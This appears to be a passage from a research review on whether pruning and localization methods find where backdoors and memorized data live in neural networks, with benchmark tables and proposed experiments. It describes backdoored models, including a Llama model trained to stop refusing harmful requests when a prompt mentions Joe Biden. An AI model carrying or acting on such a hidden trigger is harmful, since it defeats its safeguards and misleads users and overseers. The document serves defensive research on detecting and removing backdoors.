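Removing any part of a network may do some harm, so a removal test needs a comparison. Shi and colleagues compared removing each discovered circuit with removing random sets of connections of the same size. In all four cases, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random set from the rest of the model. When the random sets could include the circuit's own connections, removing the circuit for code documentation no longer did clearly more damage than removing a random set.

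Random sets are an easy comparison because most connections in a large model have little to do with any one task. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, used a harder one. They studied how four language models predict whether a living thing comes next. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should lead to a word like "engineer", and "the bridge was flooded by the" to a word like "storm". They ranked each model's connections by estimated importance to this choice, then knocked out the top 20 by replacing their signals with those from the opposite sentence.

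Their score is 1 if the model keeps its normal preference and 0 if it behaves as though it had read the opposite sentence. Knocking out the top 20 connections left scores between 0.014 and 0.056. For comparison, they knocked out the connections ranked 21 to 40, 41 to 60, and so on up to 200, as well as 100 random sets of 20 from the same range. These connections were also among the most important in the model, but even the most damaging sets left scores between 0.58 and 0.74. So the result can't be due just to removing 20 connections, or to removing fairly important ones.

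They then searched the remaining model for a backup circuit and found none that scored above 0.056. The search adds less evidence than it appears to, because the whole remaining model had already scored no higher than that.

Even a test this careful identifies the parts a model needs, which may not be where it makes the decision. One of the most important connections runs from the model's input to its first feed-forward layer. That layer has little direct effect on the choice between "engineer" and "storm", and later layers have much more. Punzo and colleagues think it prepares information about the verb for the later layers to use. Removing a component like this also disables everything that depends on it.

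### Deleting a Trojan ticket

Chen and colleagues don't report deleting a winning Trojan ticket from its dense network, and it is unclear whether anyone else has tried. The defences described above all delete whole neurons instead.

In the nearest equivalent in a language model, Yu and colleagues removed Llama's backdoor while apparently leaving nearly all of the isolated circuit in place. The full model's backdoor therefore seems to have depended on neurons that the isolated circuit did not need, which suggests that the circuit works differently alone than it does inside the full model. Deleting only the circuit would be a more direct test.

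The test would take little compute for a Trojan ticket. Chen and colleagues' main procedure trains the full network before pruning anything. The researcher would use that same network, because a copy trained from another random start would probably arrange its weights differently. They would set the weights at the ticket's 135 or so positions to zero, without retraining, and measure attack success, clean accuracy, the target class's score on triggered images, and how often clean images go to the target class.

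The comparison sets should contain the same number of weights in each layer as the ticket, with similar absolute values. Magnitude pruning favours large weights, and deleting large weights is likely to do more damage whatever they compute, so the sets need to match in size. They also need to match by layer because the first layer is so small that losing a few dozen weights there could impair how the network processes every image. If deleting the ticket damaged the backdoor more than deleting any of 100 matched sets, the p-value would be about 1%.

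| Attack success after deleting the ticket | Clean accuracy | Matched deletions | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to near zero | Barely changes | Little effect on the attack | The dense network's backdoor depends on these weights |
| Falls to near zero | Also collapses | Little effect on either | The weights matter to the network in general |
| Falls to near zero | Any result | Equally damaging | Nothing special about the ticket's weights |
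| Stays high | Barely changes | Little effect on the attack | The network has a spare, or the ticket isn't its mechanism |

The first outcome would be the best evidence so far that a Trojan ticket marks where a backdoor is. If retraining had built a new patch detector out of whatever weights pruning left, those weights would have had no special role in the original backdoor, and the outcome would be hard to explain. It still wouldn't rule out a gateway or show that all 135 weights were needed, though deleting them in smaller groups would help test whether they were.

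If the attack survived, a researcher could look for another copy of the backdoor by repeatedly pruning the damaged network and deleting each new ticket. This has to be done without retraining on poisoned images, which would let the network relearn the backdoor. If attack success collapsed after two or three deletions, while matched deletions still had no effect, the network probably had several copies of the backdoor and the first ticket was one of them. If attack success declined slowly over dozens of deletions, the backdoor was probably spread across many weights, and the first ticket was only a small sample of them. If it didn't decline at all, there would be little reason to think the tickets were the mechanism.

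## Do pruning methods find information planted in known weights?

When a search returns a circuit from a backdoored network, nobody knows the correct circuit to compare it with. Comparing it with the result of another search only shows whether the two searches agree. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing some weights in advance and letting only those weights change while the network learns something new. The new information then depends on changes to known weights, so experimenters can check whether a search finds those weights.

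### Writing a sentence into chosen neurons

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) built a benchmark called INJ, for "injection". It uses 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The language models in the study were trained too early for their data to include these sentences. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of a model, picked a random 0.1% or 1% of its feed-forward neurons, and trained only those neurons' outgoing weights until the copy had memorized the sentence.

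They then tested five methods that score every neuron by its importance to reproducing the sentence:

- **Hard Concrete** and **Slimming** come from network pruning. Both freeze the weights and learn a mask that keeps the sentence easy to predict with as few neurons as possible. Slimming's mask often settles on in-between values such as 0.4, while Hard Concrete pushes each value towards 0 or 1.
- **Zero-Out** deletes one neuron at a time and measures how much worse the prediction gets.
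- **Integrated Gradients** raises a layer's activity gradually from zero to its normal level and adds up each neuron's influence on the prediction along the way.
- **Activations** picks the most active neurons, giving more weight to those with large outgoing weights.

*Recall* is the share of the chosen neurons that a method finds. The table gives recall when the sentence was in 0.1% of the neurons. In each cell, the first figure is recall when the method could name 0.1% of the neurons, and the second is recall when it could name 0.5%. Picking neurons at random would give recall of 0.1% and 0.5% on average.

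| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | GPT2-XL (1.5 billion) | Pythia (2.8 billion) | Pythia (6.9 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56% / 94% | 48% / 68% | 49% / 87% | 46% / 82% |
| Slimming | 59% / 94% | 35% / 70% | 48% / 74% | 49% / 71% |
| Zero-Out | 54% / 91% | 14% / 32% | 17% / 27% | Not run |
| Integrated Gradients | 54% / 85% | 14% / 30% | 18% / 30% | 29% / 40% |
| Activations | 11% / 52% | 8% / 31% | 22% / 53% | 34% / 60% |

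In GPT2-XL, the information was planted in 0.1% of the neurons, or about 307. Hard Concrete's top 307 neurons included about 146 of these on average, compared with 0.3 expected by chance. This is good evidence that a learned mask can find a real mechanism, even when the search targets the behaviour directly and can use any neurons that help.

When the sentence was in 1% of the neurons and Hard Concrete could select 1%, between 50% and 70% of its picks were wrong, depending on the model. The search that produced the Llama backdoor circuit also learned a mask over neurons, in a model only slightly larger than the biggest Pythia. If that search was about as accurate, many of the circuit's neurons may not belong there.

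The benchmark makes the methods look better than they are because the chosen neurons were spread evenly over the layers and each method had to select the same share of every layer. This effectively gave the methods the number of neurons to find in each layer. Recall was lower when Chang and colleagues let the share vary between layers. The benchmark can also make the methods look worse than they are because, as Chang and colleagues point out, some of the neurons they trained may not have contributed to memorizing the sentence. A method that correctly leaves those out is still scored as having missed them.

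### Deleting what the methods find

The second benchmark, DEL, uses texts that models had memorized during ordinary training, such as poems, software licences and lists of presidents. Nobody knows which neurons store these texts, so Chang and colleagues deleted the neurons that each method picked and checked whether the model forgot the text. They chose deletion because it changes a model in only a limited way, whereas retraining the selected weights could make the model forget a text stored elsewhere.

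The models initially predicted each next token of these texts with nearly 100% accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy dropped when Chang and colleagues deleted 0.5% of the neurons in every layer but the lowest. The first figure is the drop on the target text, and the second is the average drop on the other memorized texts.

| Method | GPT2-XL | Pythia (2.8 billion) | Pythia (6.9 billion) |
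|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 / 4.8 | 53.2 / 10.5 | 57.7 / 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 / 6.4 | 45.1 / 7.0 | 48.7 / 11.3 |
| Zero-Out | 46.1 / 4.8 | 25.9 / 2.5 | Not run |
| Integrated Gradients | 40.8 / 3.4 | 30.3 / 2.1 | 32.3 / 4.9 |
| Activations | 29.5 / 4.7 | 25.5 / 6.1 | 26.8 / 8.1 |
| Random choice | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.2 |

The pruning methods erased the most, but they also damaged other texts more than Integrated Gradients did, partly because they erased more. In the largest model, deleting 0.1% of the neurons with Hard Concrete lowered scores by 29.2 points on the target text and 3.8 on the others, much like deleting 0.5% with Integrated Gradients. But in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, Integrated Gradients did less damage to other texts at a similar level of forgetting, lowering their scores by 2.1 points compared with 3.7 for Hard Concrete.

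Training rewarded the masks for *keeping* a text with few neurons, not for selecting neurons whose deletion would erase it. Their success at deletion is therefore fairly independent evidence that the full model uses the neurons they selected. The methods also ranked in broadly the same order on both benchmarks.

Deleting the neurons a search had linked to one mailing address often damaged the model's memory of other addresses, and the same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the search had failed to separate related texts or the model stores them in shared neurons. If the neurons are shared, no search could isolate a single text perfectly.

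### Planted circuits and other pruning methods

Neither benchmark tests magnitude pruning, which produced most of the Trojan tickets. Fischer and Burkholz (2021) came closer in *Plant 'n' Seek*. They hid very sparse networks inside larger random ones, then ran magnitude pruning, SNIP and two related methods on the larger networks. The hidden networks solved small problems, such as sorting points into rings or tracing a helix.

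Before training, none of the methods recovered a good hidden network. After training, the pruned networks still needed more weights than the planted networks. The methods failed even on a problem where the best solution is a single chain of positive weights, one per layer. In a five-layer network, one in 32 random chains would work. The size of a pruned network is therefore a poor guide to how small a mechanism could be.

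Fischer and Burkholz mainly measured how well the pruned networks performed, which doesn't show how many planted weights they kept. A small network needs larger weights to produce the same output as a larger network, so its weights stand out if they are copied unchanged into the larger one. Fischer and Burkholz rescaled the planted weights to prevent this. Without a similar precaution in other planting experiments, magnitude pruning could find a planted backdoor just because its weights are large.

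In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tested learned masks on circuits known by construction. They trained small transformers to carry out known algorithms and assigned each step to particular components. During training, they copied a component's activity from one input's run into another's and penalized the model if the output didn't change as the algorithm required. They added a second penalty for any effect from components outside the circuit. Without it, models could learn the task perfectly while unassigned components still influenced the answer, so assigning a computation to certain components before training doesn't by itself guarantee that it stays there.

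On 16 of these models, a search called ACDC did significantly better than learned masks over whole components (p ≈ 0.0004). ACDC goes through the connections one by one and cuts those that barely affect the output. This result seems to conflict with INJ, where learned masks beat one-at-a-time deletion. The results may differ because Zero-Out restores each neuron before testing the next, while ACDC leaves its cuts in place, so each test includes the effects of earlier cuts.

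### LACUNA's scattered weights

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted information in individual weights instead of whole neurons. They wanted to test *unlearning*, which tries to make a trained model forget particular data. Their models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, learned the personal details of 1,200 invented people, including email addresses and driver's licence numbers.

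They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights, leaving out a few parts of the model such as the last two layers. Text about a person could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change any weight. Three groups were to be forgotten and three remembered, so the information to be forgotten was in 15% of the eligible weights. With only 1% or 2% per group, neither model memorized enough to be useful.

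Boglioni and colleagues tested three unlearning methods. AlphaEdit changes feed-forward layers that earlier research had linked to factual knowledge. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to change. SimNPO makes the unwanted answers less likely without locating where the information is stored. For comparison, they ran a simple unlearning method that changed only the weights where the information had been planted.

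They scored each weight by how much, or in what direction, unlearning had changed it. Their measure of precision is the area under the ROC curve,

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{in}} > s_{\text{out}}),$$

where $s_{\text{in}}$ is the score of a random weight that held the information and $s_{\text{out}}$ is the score of a random weight that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They tried several ways of scoring and reported the one most favourable to each method.

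| Method | AUC across both models and four kinds of detail |
|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 0.500–0.501 |
| SimNPO | 0.512–0.516 |
| Simple method with the answer key | 0.910–0.915 |

MemFlex and SimNPO often made the model forget anyway. After MemFlex, the smaller model got none of the tokens in the targeted licence numbers right, although its AUC was exactly 0.500, which is chance level. So a behaviour can disappear even when the edited weights aren't where it was stored. This is less of a problem for DEL, because deleting neurons gives much less freedom than retraining them.

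The test puts AlphaEdit and MemFlex at a disadvantage because the planted weights were scattered at random, so choosing the right layer or module couldn't raise the score much. But Boglioni and colleagues measured precision inside the parts these methods selected, and it was no better.

INJ didn't test any pruning method. Magnitude pruning might do badly because the planted weights don't look unusual. A classifier trying to recognize them from the distribution of their values scored 0.485, compared with 0.438 for guessing. A learned mask over individual weights might do better, but INJ tested masks only over whole neurons.

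### Does this carry over to backdoors?

These experiments show that some searches can find a local mechanism when there is one. But a backdoor learned from poisoned data may not be local, because training can change every weight in ordinary poisoning.

A backdoor can also depend on weights that poisoning barely changed. Hughes and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to stop refusing harmful requests when a prompt contained phrases referring to Joe Biden. Mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%. Training had apparently linked the new behaviour to something the model had already learned about prominent American politicians. Riaño and colleagues suspected a similar overlap with existing learning when pruning failed to remove their backdoors.

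This complicates scoring even when the experimenter chooses the weights. Suppose a classifier already detects bright edges, and training on the trigger changes only a few later weights that connect those edges to "automobile". A subnetwork that carries out the backdoor on its own needs the edge detectors as well as the changed weights. Scoring it against the changed weights alone would count the edge detectors as errors, although the backdoor uses them.

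### The overlap test

The missing experiment is to plant a backdoor in chosen weights and see whether pruning finds them. For the network that gave the 135-weight ticket, it could go like this:

1. Train the network on clean images and save a copy.
2. Choose 1% of the weights at random within each layer, about 2,700 in all.
3. Train on poisoned images while everything else stays frozen, including the normalization layers.
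4. Check that the trigger works, and that it stops working when the chosen weights go back to their saved values.
5. Prune to 135 weights *without retraining*, and count how many of the chosen weights survive.

If the ticket were a random selection, the expected number would be

$$135 \times 0.01 = 1.35.$$

A random ticket would contain at least one of the chosen weights about 74% of the time, so finding one or two would not be evidence that pruning had located them. It would contain five or more only about 1% of the time. Choosing 1% of *each* layer keeps the expected number of chosen weights in a random ticket at 1.35, even if pruning keeps more weights in some layers than in others.

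Pruning could still favour the chosen weights because training had made them larger. To check, researchers could choose a second 1% of the weights and train them on a harmless task for about as long. If the ticket held 30 weights from the backdoor set and 2 from the harmless set, pruning would have found something specific to the backdoor. If the ticket held 30 and 28, pruning would mostly have found recently trained weights.

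A ticket with none of the chosen weights would be even more informative. All its weights would have the same values as in the clean network, so the planted backdoor couldn't explain any response to the trigger. Either pruning had created the response or it had exposed a weakness the clean network already had. For a ticket with some of the chosen weights, researchers could reset those weights to their clean values. If the ticket still responded to the trigger, it wouldn't need the planted changes either.

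Repeating the experiment while letting training change 10% or 50% of the weights would test whether a small ticket implies a small backdoor. Training might use only a few of those weights, so researchers should restore random portions of them to see how widely the backdoor had spread. If a widely spread backdoor also gave a working 135-weight ticket, the ticket's size would be weak evidence of how localized the backdoor was.

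Nobody seems to have published this test for a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues pruned backdoored models but didn't confine the backdoors to chosen weights, while Boglioni and colleagues confined personal details to chosen weights but didn't prune. A first step would be to run a pruning method on the models that Boglioni and colleagues released with their masks. A random selection of 135 eligible weights would include about 20 that hold the details to be forgotten, so a useful method would have to find clearly more than 20.
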